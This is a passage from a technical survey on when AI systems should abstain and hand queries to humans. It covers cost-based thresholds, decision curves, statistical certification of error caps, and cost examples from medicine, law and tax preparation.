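| 0.10 | 33.7% | 0.6% | 0.673 |

A cutoff of 0.40 had the lowest total cost, and the formula's cutoff of 0.20 cost 18% more. The coverage and risk figures imply that about 16% of the tickets scored between 0.3 and 0.4 were misrouted, and about 27% of those scored between 0.4 and 0.5, so the true error rate reached 20% at a score of around 0.4. Chow's rule was right to set the threshold at a 20% chance of error, but the classifier was underconfident, so its scores overstated that chance. Gupta found the better cutoff by adding up the costs of each one on a calibration set, which requires graded examples but not calibrated scores.

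The alternative is to refit the scores first. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compared refitting the scores and using one cutoff with keeping the original scores and choosing a separate cutoff for each bucket of items. Each method reduced the cost per item by up to 0.028 relative to a single cutoff on the original scores; answering everything had a cost of 0.306 per item. The two methods perform alike because refitting within a bucket changes the scores' values but not their order, so the choice depends on whether the operator would rather maintain one cutoff or a table of them.

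Neither repair helps if the scores carry no information. Gupta also prompted four language models to route the tickets and state their confidence. GPT-4o-mini, when shown examples, gave 100% confidence on every ticket and was right on 45.9%. Recalibration changed the confidence to 48% on every ticket, and the rule then sent them all to a human. It did the same in six of the seven other tests of prompted models. These models were small or older and saw at most 24 examples, against more than 33,000 for the trained classifiers, so the result is weak evidence about what language models can do with better instructions. But in each case the rule was right to send every ticket to a human, because automatic routing would have cost more than human triage.

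### Costs that differ between queries

A bank's assistant that gives the wrong opening hours causes less trouble than one that gives the wrong transfer limit. Chow's rule still works when costs differ between queries, because it is applied to each query separately. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the cost of rejecting a query x as c(x), and the cost of an error can likewise be written as e(x). The system answers when the probability of an error, p(x), is less than c(x)/e(x).

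Suppose that in every band of the running example, half the queries have e = 2 and half have e = 25. The best single threshold is based on the average error cost, 13.5. With it, the system answers only band A, at a total cost of 6,350. With separate thresholds, the system answers bands A to D for the low-stakes queries and only band A for the others, which reduces the total cost to 5,000. A deployer who can't tell the two kinds of query apart has to use the average and loses this saving.

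### Limited review capacity

So far, the system could abstain as often as the costs justified, but reviewers' time is often limited. If staff can take only 2,000 of the 10,000 cases, coverage must be at least 80%. The system then answers bands A and B and 1,000 of the 1,500 drafts in band C, and 460 of the 8,000 answers it shows are wrong, a selective risk of about 5.8%. This threshold is the score that 80% of drafts fall below, so the deployer needs no cost figures to set it.

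The deployer can still use the costs to judge whether the limit is a good one. At e = 10, the best policy defers 3,000 queries, and a limit of 2,000 raises the total cost from 5,600 to 6,600. Each additional review in band C costs 1 and prevents 0.2 errors on average, which saves 2. The deployer should therefore be willing to pay up to 1 more per review to add capacity, until capacity reaches 3,000. At e = 2, the best policy defers only 500 queries, so using the remaining capacity for 1,500 more would waste the reviewers' time.

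With a fixed threshold, the review workload also rises and falls with traffic. If traffic doubles for a day, reviewers receive 4,000 cases at the same τ, twice as many as they can handle. The operator must then leave the excess cases unanswered, make users wait, or raise τ and accept more errors.

### Uncertain costs and decision curves

Deployers rarely know e precisely. If they can assign probabilities to its possible values, they should use the mean, because the total cost rises linearly with e. The mean can be well above the most likely value. For example, if e has a 90% chance of being 5 and a 10% chance of being 100, the deployer should use 14.5. In the running example, that means answering only band A instead of choosing between A–B and A–C.

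Without such probabilities, a deployer can compare policies over a range of plausible costs. Zellinger and Thomson recommend tabulating the best choice across the range, since it is often the same over a wide stretch. In medicine the standard tool is the decision curve, which Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain through the decision to biopsy for prostate cancer. The curve plots a quantity called net benefit against the threshold. For abstention, with N queries, it becomes

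net benefit = errors caught/N − (false alarms/N) × τ/(1 − τ).

The factor τ/(1 − τ) is the weight of a false alarm relative to a caught error. At τ = 0.1 it is one ninth, so nine false alarms cancel out one caught error. Answering every query has a net benefit of zero. The table compares the best policies from the running example with abstaining on every query.

| e | τ | Bands withheld | Net benefit | Net benefit of withholding everything |
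|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | E | 0.020 | −0.730 |
| 10 | 0.10 | C–E | 0.088 | 0.039 |
| 25 | 0.04 | B–E | 0.109 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.01 | A–E | 0.126 | 0.126 |

A net benefit of 0.088 is equivalent to catching 88 errors in every 1,000 queries with no false alarms. If reviewers can take only 2,000 cases, the net benefit at τ = 0.1 drops to 0.077. Singh, Shah and Vickers call this lower figure the realised net benefit in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, and give the example of a model for intensive-care admissions in a hospital with three free beds.

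The net benefit figures in the table can be compared along a row, where the threshold is the same, but not down a column, where it changes. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that net benefit gives a caught error the same value at every threshold, while the penalty for a false alarm changes with the threshold, so figures from different thresholds are on different scales.

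To use a decision curve, the people responsible first agree on a range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues plot thresholds only up to 20% for biopsies, because they argue that no patient or doctor could reasonably require a higher risk of cancer before accepting one. A deployer who is sure that an error is between 5 and 25 times as bad as an abstention would look at thresholds from 0.04 to 0.20. If one detector has the highest net benefit across that range, the deployer can choose it without deciding exactly how much worse an error is, but still has to choose a value for τ.

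Decision curves also reveal bad calibration, which AUROC doesn't measure. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every predicted risk by ten, so that a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would be told 4% and decline the biopsy. Millard and colleagues suggest plotting a second curve of the net benefit the same model would have if perfectly calibrated. The gap between the curves is the net benefit that recalibration alone could recover.

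### The price that a threshold implies

A more basic objection is that some harms can't be quantified. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast irradiation, describes the profit from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one as unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) say that Pauker and Kassirer's threshold has seen limited use because it requires every cost to be quantified in advance. They ask how anyone would quantify the psychological and social costs of a preventive double mastectomy.

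It is difficult to put a dollar figure on an error. Zellinger and Thomson define the price of an error as the payment that would leave the deploying organisation indifferent between suffering the error and taking the money. For medical diagnosis, they multiply a malpractice payout of about $500,000 by an estimated 1-in-1,500 chance that a diagnostic error leads to a claim, and get $333. This figure covers what the provider might pay, but not the harm to patients who never sue.

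The reply is that declining to name a price doesn't avoid one, because any threshold implies it. A system that answers when p is below τ treats an error as costing 1/τ abstentions. The bank with τ = 0.25 has priced a wrong answer at four abstentions, assuming its scores are calibrated, whether or not anyone there thought about it. The running example gives these ranges:

| Bands answered | Implied cost of an error, in abstentions |
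|---|---|
| A–E | Below 1.4 |
| A–D | 1.4 to 2.3 |
| A–C | 2.3 to 5 |
| A–B | 5 to 12.5 |
| A | 12.5 to 50 |
| None | Above 50 |

A cap on selective risk implies a weight for errors relative to abstentions, which depends on the error rate of the last answers let in, not the average error rate. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts that Chow made this connection in 1970 by relating the rejection threshold to the slope of the curve of errors against rejections. In the running example, the last answers let in under a 5% cap come from band C, so the cap weights one error the same as 5 abstentions, not 20.

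Nixon and colleagues turn this into a practical method. Instead of asking for costs, they start from the probability and ask whether the implied ratio is acceptable. Their example is a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, who has about a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics would be justified only if failing to treat were at least 16 times as bad as treating needlessly. A doctor can judge that to be false without putting a number on either harm. A deployer can ask the same kind of question about an abstention threshold: would the bank accept four needless handovers to staff to prevent one customer from receiving a wrong transfer limit? (At τ = 0.25 the exact exchange rate is three false alarms per caught error, so the bank would not.)

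Any threshold implies a ratio between the cost of an error and the cost of an abstention, but that ratio isn't necessarily right or one that anyone endorses. A threshold set by staffing reflects the number of reviewers, not how bad errors are. People may also reject a ratio that follows from their own stated costs. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have made little use of the threshold model because its thresholds have typically looked implausibly different from those they act on. The researchers suggest that people often don't decide by expected cost, and that the original model didn't explicitly account for how much a particular patient minds one harm compared with another.

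When a deployer leaves the decision to the model, the model's choices still imply a cost for an error relative to an escalation. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave models a prediction task along with the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for that kind of case, then asked whether to act or escalate. Without any instruction about costs, GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate when the rule's accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano when it was 91%. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano would therefore have raised the implied cost of an error from about 2 escalations to about 11.

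## Setting the threshold to cap the error rate

A deployer who can't quantify the harm of an error may still be able to say how many errors are tolerable. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver when it is unsure. It is hard to say how bad a needless handover is compared with a wrong decision by the autopilot, so they instead set a cap, α, on the risk.

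The cap should not be the cost ratio from Chow's rule. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends setting α = c/e, the cost of an abstention divided by the cost of an error. But that ratio is the right limit for the last answer shown, and α limits the average. If the system answers a share q of queries and its selective risk equals c/e, the cost per query is

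q × (c/e) × e + (1 − q) × c = c,

which is exactly what it would cost to answer nothing. In the running example with e = 10, a 10% cap leads to a total cost of 10,000, against 5,600 for the best threshold. A better source for α is an outside standard, such as the error rate of the staff who would otherwise answer.

### The procedure

Selective risk measured on a sample is only an estimate, so the deployer also chooses a failure probability, δ, usually 5% or 10%. The procedure then has four steps.

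1. Freeze the model, prompt, detector and grading rule, and draw a calibration set from the traffic the system will serve.
2. Choose the candidate thresholds, and the order for testing them, before looking at any grades.
3. At each candidate, count the answers it would show, n, and the errors among them, k. Compute an upper confidence bound on the selective risk.
4. Start with the strictest candidate and move to looser ones for as long as the bound is at most α. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

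The threshold this produces satisfies

P(selective risk ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the random draw of the calibration set. If many deployers each drew their own calibration set and followed these steps, at most a fraction δ of them would get a threshold whose true selective risk exceeds the cap.

The exact bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the error rate b at which a sample of n answers would contain k errors or fewer with probability δ:

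Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ.

Hoeffding's bound is simpler but looser:

k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

Suppose the bank from the earlier example draws about 2,860 queries and its detector behaves exactly as in the running example. With δ = 5%, the bounds are as follows.

| Bands shown | Answers shown | Errors | Observed risk | Exact bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
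| A | 1,430 | 29 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 5.3% |
| A–B | 2,000 | 74 | 3.7% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| A–C | 2,430 | 160 | 6.6% | 7.5% | 9.1% |

Under a 5% cap, bands A and A–B pass with the exact bound and A–C fails, so the bank answers 70% of queries. With Hoeffding's bound, even band A fails, so the bank can't certify any threshold from the same data. Hoeffding's bound is looser here because it allows for the sampling variation of an error rate near 50%, and low error rates vary much less. The exact bound takes a few lines of code, so there is little reason to use Hoeffding's when each answer is either right or wrong.

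### Why the best observed threshold is too optimistic

Without the bound, a threshold can appear to meet the cap when its true risk is above it. For example, a threshold with a true selective risk of 6% will produce 10 errors or fewer in 200 answers about a third of the time, and so appear to meet a 5% cap. Choosing the loosest threshold whose observed risk is under the cap makes this mistake more likely, because it tends to select thresholds that look good by luck.

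A confidence bound fixes the problem for one threshold, but not for a search over many. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of falling below the true risk. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance of at least one false pass in N independent tests as 1 − (1 − δ)^N, which is 64% for 20 tests with δ = 0.05. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their answers, so the actual chance is lower, but it can be well above 5%.

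One remedy is to divide δ by the number of candidates, known as the Bonferroni correction. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, prove that this works for language models if the deployer fixes the candidates in advance. It costs coverage. With 20 candidates, the exact bound for 74 errors in 2,000 answers rises from 4.5% to slightly over 5%, so A–B no longer passes. (Anyone implementing their method should follow the theorem. The printed algorithm tests every calibration score at the full δ and keeps the loosest that passes, which the theorem doesn't cover.)

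Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search, so with m calibration examples they test only about log₂ m thresholds, or 13 for a set of 5,000, and divide δ among those. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) instead describes choosing the threshold on one graded set and testing it once on a second. This needs no correction for multiple tests but requires more graded answers.

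Fixed-sequence testing, the method in step 4, uses the full δ at every threshold and needs only one graded set. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) applied this method from multiple-testing statistics to the problem. Call a threshold bad if its true risk is over the cap. The procedure tests the candidates in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, so it can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes. The chance of that is at most δ, so the chance of certifying any bad threshold is also at most δ.

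The proof doesn't assume that looser thresholds are riskier. Testing them in a poor order may stop the scan early and lose coverage, but the guarantee still holds. Choosing the order after seeing the grades would invalidate the guarantee, as would resuming the scan after a failure because the next threshold looks better, or adding examples to the calibration set until the test passes.

The scan must start at a threshold that leaves enough answers to certify the cap. Certifying a 5% cap at 95% confidence takes at least 59 answers, even if all are correct, so a scan that starts at a threshold with only 30 answers fails immediately. In their experiment on image classification, Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped thresholds with fewer than 25 answers. That minimum was high enough for their 15% cap but would be too low for a 5% cap. A deployer can use the calibration scores to choose the starting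 point, as long as they don't look at the grades.

### How many graded answers a cap requires

With no errors in n answers, the exact bound simplifies to 1 − δ^(1/n), so the smallest sample that can certify a cap is

n = ln δ / ln(1 − α), rounded up.

Certifying with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most α takes roughly 3/α answers if none of them is wrong. A 5% cap needs 59 answers, a 2% cap needs 149 and a 1% cap needs 299. If one answer is wrong, the 1% cap needs 473. Hoeffding's bound would require almost 15,000 answers to certify the 1% cap, even with no errors.

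These minimum sample sizes are too small in practice, because a good system will usually make some errors. If the true selective risk is 0.5%, half of a 1% cap, a sample of 299 answers contains no errors only 22% of the time, so the system fails the test 78% of the time despite meeting the cap.

Bands A and B of the running example have a true risk of 3.7%, so 7 errors would be typical in a sample of 200 shown answers. The observed risk would be 3.5%, but the exact bound is about 6.5%, so the threshold fails a 5% cap. It passes only if the sample has 4 errors or fewer, which happens about 13% of the time. With 2,000 shown answers, it passes with up to 83 errors, which happens about 86% of the time. A failed test on a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the system is over its cap.

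All of these figures count shown answers. To get 2,000 of them at 70% coverage, the bank must run about 2,860 queries through the system, but its experts don't need to grade drafts that score above the loosest candidate threshold. This saves them a lot of time when coverage is low.

### From image classifiers to language models

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their procedure on image classifiers. One, which sorted small photographs into ten categories, had an error rate of 6.5%. With a cap of 1% and a failure probability of 0.1%, it answered 79% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. They calibrated on about 5,000 images, which is more examples than most deployers of language models could afford to have experts grade.

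Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee, that the risk is at most α when averaged over both possible calibration sets and future queries (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, *Conformal Risk Control*, 2022). The risk can therefore exceed α for some calibration sets if it is below α for others. One of the paper's tests, on images of gut polyps, set a 10% cap on the average share of each polyp that the system missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean was 9.87% and the standard deviation 1.14 percentage points, which implies that many individual splits were over 10%. A deployer calibrates only once, so the high-probability guarantee is usually more relevant.

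The method also requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, but selective risk can rise. If a system shows 100 answers, 5 of them wrong, and a stricter threshold withholds one correct answer, the selective risk rises from 5% to 5.05%. Standard conformal risk control can instead cap wrong answers as a share of all queries, which meets the requirement but is a more lenient target. In the running example, a 5% cap on that share would let the system answer 82% of queries with a selective risk of 6.1%.

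Two recent papers adapt the method to selective risk. Both start by rewriting the cap. Each correct answer shown counts as −α, each wrong one as 1 − α, and each abstention as 0, and the cap holds if the average is zero or less. At a 5% cap, one wrong answer uses up the allowance from 19 correct ones. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves that the excess over the cap is limited by how far the chosen threshold moves when one example leaves the calibration set. If K is the largest such move, counted in positions along the ranked answers, selective risk can exceed α by at most

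2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1),

where n is here the size of the whole calibration set. With 2,000 examples, a 5% cap and an expected K of 10, that is just under one percentage point. The deployer can estimate E[K] by resampling the calibration set, and it should be small if the detector ranks answers reasonably well.

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, offer a guarantee that holds only as the calibration set grows without limit. With a cap of 15%, their method had average error rates of 14.3% on questions about a conversation and 13.8% on medical questions. It answered 6 to 7 percentage points more of the questions than a method based on Hoeffding's bound. The exact bound would have been a harder baseline to beat, and its guarantee holds even on small samples.

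*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies the high-probability approach to language models. It computes either the exact bound or Hoeffding's bound on the error rate at each threshold, and a threshold passes if its bound is no higher than the cap. A fixed-sequence scan then picks the loosest threshold that passes along with every stricter one. Taken literally, this rule would usually certify nothing, because a threshold that shows only one answer can never pass. The scan therefore needs to start at a threshold that shows enough answers to pass. In tests of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of questions, the average error rate over 100 random splits stayed below every cap tested. With a 15% cap, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still showed 85% of its correct answers to common-sense questions.

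The guarantee concerns how often individual splits exceed the cap, so an average error below the cap does not test it directly. One of the COIN results suggests that some splits did exceed it. On the common-sense questions, the looser Hoeffding bound generally retained more correct answers than the exact bound. That should be impossible on the same data, because any threshold that passes Hoeffding's bound also passes the exact one. The likely explanation is that Wang and colleagues gave a split a score of zero if its test error was over the cap, which penalised the exact bound because its error rates were closer to the cap. Some of those splits would have exceeded the cap only because of noise in the test set, and δ = 5% permits a few real excesses.

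### The abstention floor

The base error rate alone sets a minimum on how much a system must abstain to meet a cap. Let q be coverage, so that the system withholds a share 1 − q of drafts. Every error is in either a shown draft or a withheld one. If the cap holds, errors in shown drafts make up at most αq of all queries. Errors in withheld drafts make up at most 1 − q, which happens when every withheld draft is wrong. Therefore

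μ ≤ αq + (1 − q),

and rearranging gives

1 − q ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

Kotte calls this the abstention floor and proves that a perfect detector reaches it when each answer is either right or wrong. In the running example, μ is 13.5%, so a 5% cap requires the system to abstain on at least 0.085/0.95, or 8.9%, of queries. The table compares the floor with the abstention rate that the example's detector needs, before any allowance for sampling error.

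| Cap α | Abstention with a perfect detector | Abstention with the example's detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 8.9% | 24% |
| 2% | 11.7% | 50% |
| 1% | 12.6% | 100% |

The floor on abstention hardly rises as the cap tightens, because a perfect detector never has to withhold more than the 13.5% of drafts that are wrong. The actual detector has to withhold more and more correct answers for each error it removes. At a 5% cap, about 15 of its 24 percentage points of abstention come from imperfect ranking, and a better detector could in principle recover them. Only a model that makes fewer errors would reduce the other 9 points.

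A deployer can use the floor to rule out an unreachable target before building a detector. Computing it requires only an estimate of μ, which a few hundred graded drafts provide. For example, the 3-billion-parameter model in Kotte's tests was wrong on 84% of one set of factual questions. To meet a 10% cap, it would have to decline at least 82% of them, whatever detector it used.

### How often certification succeeds

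Kotte tested how often these methods certify any threshold, using 716 configurations. Each configuration combined one of six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, one of eight datasets, one of six detectors and a cap of 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%, with δ = 10%. The tasks were extracting names from text, answering factual questions, answering multiple-choice questions and filling in structured records.

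Kotte compared three tests in a fixed-sequence scan. The first used Hoeffding's bound, and the second used the empirical Bernstein bound, which is tighter when losses vary little. The third was a betting test, which starts with an imaginary stake of 1, bets on each graded answer that the risk is under the cap, and certifies the threshold if the stake reaches 1/δ.

| Test | Certified, of 716 | Of the 88 with low variance | Of the other 628 |
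|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 (7.1%) | 47 | 4 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 (10.1%) | 65 | 7 |
| Betting | 80 (11.2%) | 72 | 8 |

Nearly all the successes had losses that varied little, mostly in the structured records task, where the average loss was only 3%. In the other tasks, where average losses ran from 33% to 80%, even the best test certified only about one configuration in 80. Looser caps helped somewhat. At a cap of 40%, a higher error rate than most deployers would want to advertise, 28% of configurations passed for name extraction, 19% for multiple choice, and 13% for factual questions.

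The thresholds that did pass were reliable. Over five random splits of the data, the betting test certified 409 configurations, and one exceeded its cap on the test set. This failure rate is far below the 10% that δ allows, so the tests were conservative.

Kotte attributes the low counts mainly to the abstention floor, but the floor can't explain all of them. The 72-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 17% on multiple-choice humanities questions, so a 10% cap required it to abstain on at least 7.8% of them. No threshold passed, even though this floor is modest. The model had only detectors based on token probabilities, whose AUROC on that dataset averaged about 0.53 to 0.54 across models, barely better than random. The dataset was also small, with 240 of its 400 questions used for calibration.

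The scan itself may have prevented some certifications. It began at the strictest threshold at which at least 20 calibration answers were shown. At caps of 20% or lower, none of the three tests can certify a threshold with only 20 shown answers, even if all are correct, so the scan could have stopped at its first step when a detector's scores were finely spread. Using the exact bound and starting the scan at a looser threshold would probably have produced more certifications, as would using newer models with lower error rates.

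Kotte also tuned thresholds on the calibration data for a 10% target with no allowance for sampling error. These thresholds carry no guarantee, but their error rates exceeded the target in only 7.5% to 12.5% of settings, about the failure rate that δ = 10% permits. However, they abstained on about 85% of inputs on average, and the deployer couldn't tell which settings would fail. The certified thresholds abstained on only 7.5% on average, but the two averages aren't comparable because the certified one covers only the configurations easy enough to certify.

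### What the cap doesn't cover

A cap on the error rate counts wrong opening hours the same as a wrong transfer limit. If some errors are worse than others, the deployer can score the loss from each answer between 0 and 1 and cap the average loss instead. Fixed-sequence testing still works, but the exact bound doesn't apply to graded losses, so the deployer would need one of the more general bounds and a larger sample.

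The cap limits only the average error rate, so the chance of error can be much higher for a single answer or a whole group of users. Suppose a tenth of the bank's shown answers go to business customers and 32% of those are wrong, while only 2% of the rest are. The overall selective risk is 5%, so the system meets its 5% cap. Certifying each group separately at that cap, as Salem and colleagues aim to do, requires at least 59 graded answers from every group, and realistically many hundreds.

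The guarantee depends on accurate grading. For open-ended questions, Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its text similarity to the reference answer scored above 0.7. A threshold certified this way caps how often answers score 0.7 or lower, and an answer with one wrong digit may well score higher. If graders miss a third of errors, the true error rate could be 7.5% when the certified rate is 5%.

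Every bound in this section assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the calibration set. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and deployed on another, selective risk exceeded the cap in 14 of 16 cases. A larger calibration set from the same dataset would not have helped, because it would only have given a more precise estimate of the risk on that dataset.

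## How error costs differ between medicine, law, finance and customer service

Chow's rule requires the cost of an error relative to the cost of an abstention, and hardly anyone has measured that ratio. Only one of the experiments described below, on US tax returns, bases its costs on real charges. The others use ratios that the researchers chose for illustration or varied by design. It is easier to find out who bears the consequences of a missed error, whether anyone is likely to catch it in time, and who takes over after an abstention. Those facts often show whether to raise or lower the threshold, though not its exact value.

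### Medicine

In medicine, the patient bears the harm from a missed error, and some of that harm is permanent. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, underrated the urgency of up to 52% of emergency cases, including respiratory failure. A patient who follows such advice may stay at home, where nobody will notice the mistake until the patient gets worse. An abstention that sends the patient to a doctor means an appointment and some delay, which is usually a small burden by comparison, but not for someone who can't reach a doctor.

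The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it advises health professionals who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify.

Liu and colleagues tested whether models take the costs of errors into account. They gave four open-weight models the records of 768 women, 268 of whom had diabetes or later developed it, and asked them to rate each woman's risk as HIGH or LOW. If a HIGH rating sends the patient to a doctor, an overlooked case is like a missed error and a needless referral is like a false alarm. The table shows the ratings when the prompt didn't mention costs.

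| Model | Diabetes cases rated HIGH | Other patients rated HIGH |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 51% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 53% |

Each model therefore has a default operating point that nobody at the hospital chose. If the hospital replaced Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen-2.5-7B, it would catch about 27 more cases but needlessly refer about 105 more patients, or nearly four extra false alarms for each extra case caught.

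The researchers then added a sentence saying how much worse one kind of error was than the other, using 11 ratios from 20:1 to 1:20 and three wordings. Raising the penalty for overlooked cases should push ratings towards HIGH, and raising it for needless referrals should push them towards LOW. When the stated penalty rose from 2 to 20, ratings moved the right way for both kinds of error in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording. These were the two larger models with the original wording, and both models failed with the other two wordings. With one of those wordings, Qwen-2.5-32B moved towards LOW as the penalty for overlooked cases rose. Stating that the two errors were equally bad moved all four models towards LOW.

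The models date from 2024 and answered without reasoning first, so newer ones may do better. They failed even though their activations contained information about the patient's risk. A simple probe on each model's activations separated the diabetes cases from the others with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, about as well as conventional classifiers do on this dataset. A hospital with access to the activations could calibrate the risk estimate from such a probe and set the cutoff itself. Liu and colleagues don't recommend a cost ratio and expect the acceptable trade-off to vary with the patient and the setting.

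### Law

A lawyer who files a false citation risks a fine, and the client may lose credibility with the court. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. Anyone can expose an invented case by looking it up, but 933 of the tracked matters involved a real authority cited for a point it doesn't support, which a reader has to study the case to notice.

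When a tool abstains, the lawyer has to do an extra lookup, so a cautious tool does little harm. Professional duty also favours caution, because courts expect lawyers to read and verify every authority they cite, whatever tool found it. The State Bar of California has proposed amending its rules to require lawyers to verify citations, and Texas has proposed requiring whoever signs a filing to vouch that its citations are not fabricated. Demir argues that because the lawyer remains responsible, the lawyer or firm, not the vendor, should choose the operating point.

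Most legal benchmarks include the correct answer among the options, so they can't test whether a model notices that the right authority is missing. Demir tested this with CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model must choose which of five holdings (court rulings on a point of law) the case is cited for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer became a sixth option, that none of the holdings applies.

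The ten models tested were six ordinary language models and four decision models, a type introduced in September 2026 that returns a probability for each option instead of text. The table gives results for six of the ten. False abstention is the share of items with a correct holding on which the model chose "none".

| Model | Type | Missing authority recognised | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
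| Jev 1.14 | Decision model | 69.9% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision model | 59.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision model | 43.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model | 62.2% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Language model | 38.4% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Language model | 14.4% | 2.1% |

As tested, each language model has only one operating point. With a decision model, the user can adjust a threshold on the probability of "none". Adjusting pplx-decider's threshold until false abstention reaches 4.2% raises recognition from 43.5% to 57.7%. Gemini still does better at that rate of false abstention, with 62.2%, but a firm that wanted more caution could adjust pplx-decider's threshold further.

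The usefulness of a "none" answer depends on how often the authority is missing. Demir designed the test so that it was missing from 31% of the items. At 57.7% recognition and 4.2% false abstention, 86% of the "none" answers are right. If the authority were missing from only one search in twenty, 42% would be right at the same rates. The test also doesn't cover other ways authority can fail, such as a later court overruling the case.

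Demir also tried accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed with it. On held-out items, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review, and few lawyers would dispute that it is. Deciding how many more answers to send for review requires a better estimate of this ratio. Demir tried values of 1, 5 and 10 and knows of no empirical estimate for legal research. At 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent over half of the items to a person and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less.

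Many firms can't send confidential client material to an outside service, which limits the detectors they can use. Demir therefore trained Qwen3-8B, which can run on a firm's own hardware, to imitate Jev's probabilities. The trained model detected 68.8% of the missing authorities with 24.6% false abstention, nearly matching Jev.

### Finance

Financial errors are easier to price because the loss is already in money, and a bank or taxpayer can often correct the mistake later. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, had models calculate the tax owed in 100 invented US cases and charged each result as follows:

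- Overstating the tax costs the amount overpaid.
- Understating it costs 20% of the shortfall, the penalty in the US tax code, if the shortfall is more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the tax owed.
- A smaller understatement costs nothing.
- Abstaining costs $270, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives as the average American's spending on filing taxes.

In the best-performing design, the model translated the facts of each case into a short program, and a solver ran it against a hand-coded version of the tax rules. The system abstained if the program failed to run. Stricter versions also abstained unless two attempts gave the same answer.

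| Model and rule for answering | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one program | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1, two programs agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |
| GPT-4.1, program agrees with a direct answer | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143.10 |
| GPT-5, one program | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5, two programs agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |

For GPT-4.1, requiring two programs to agree lowered the total cost of errors by about $23,200 and added $2,430 in abstentions. For GPT-5, the same rule wasted money. Errors cost $228 in total with or without it, while the extra abstentions cost $1,350. GPT-5's nine errors with one program averaged only $25, less than a tenth of the cost of an abstention, so there was no reason to abstain more often. Eliminating errors altogether was also poor value, as GPT-4.1's third row shows. (The paper's text attributes the $15.78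 to the two-program rule, but its results table attributes it to a single program.)

The number of errors was therefore a poor guide to their cost, and a few large mistakes made up most of the totals. A hundred cases are too few to estimate the cost of such mistakes precisely. The 90% margin of error on the $247.99 is $341.76. The $270 also leaves out the 13 hours that the average filer spends, according to the IRS, so an abstention may cost the taxpayer more than the study assumes. Jurayj and colleagues assume that the company offering the service pays for its mistakes. If taxpayers pay instead, the company has less reason to abstain.

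Some tax questions can't be answered because the stated facts contradict each other. In *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), a separate check that could overrule the solver restored abstention in 70–83% of such cases and reduced accuracy on sound cases by at most 5.1 percentage points.

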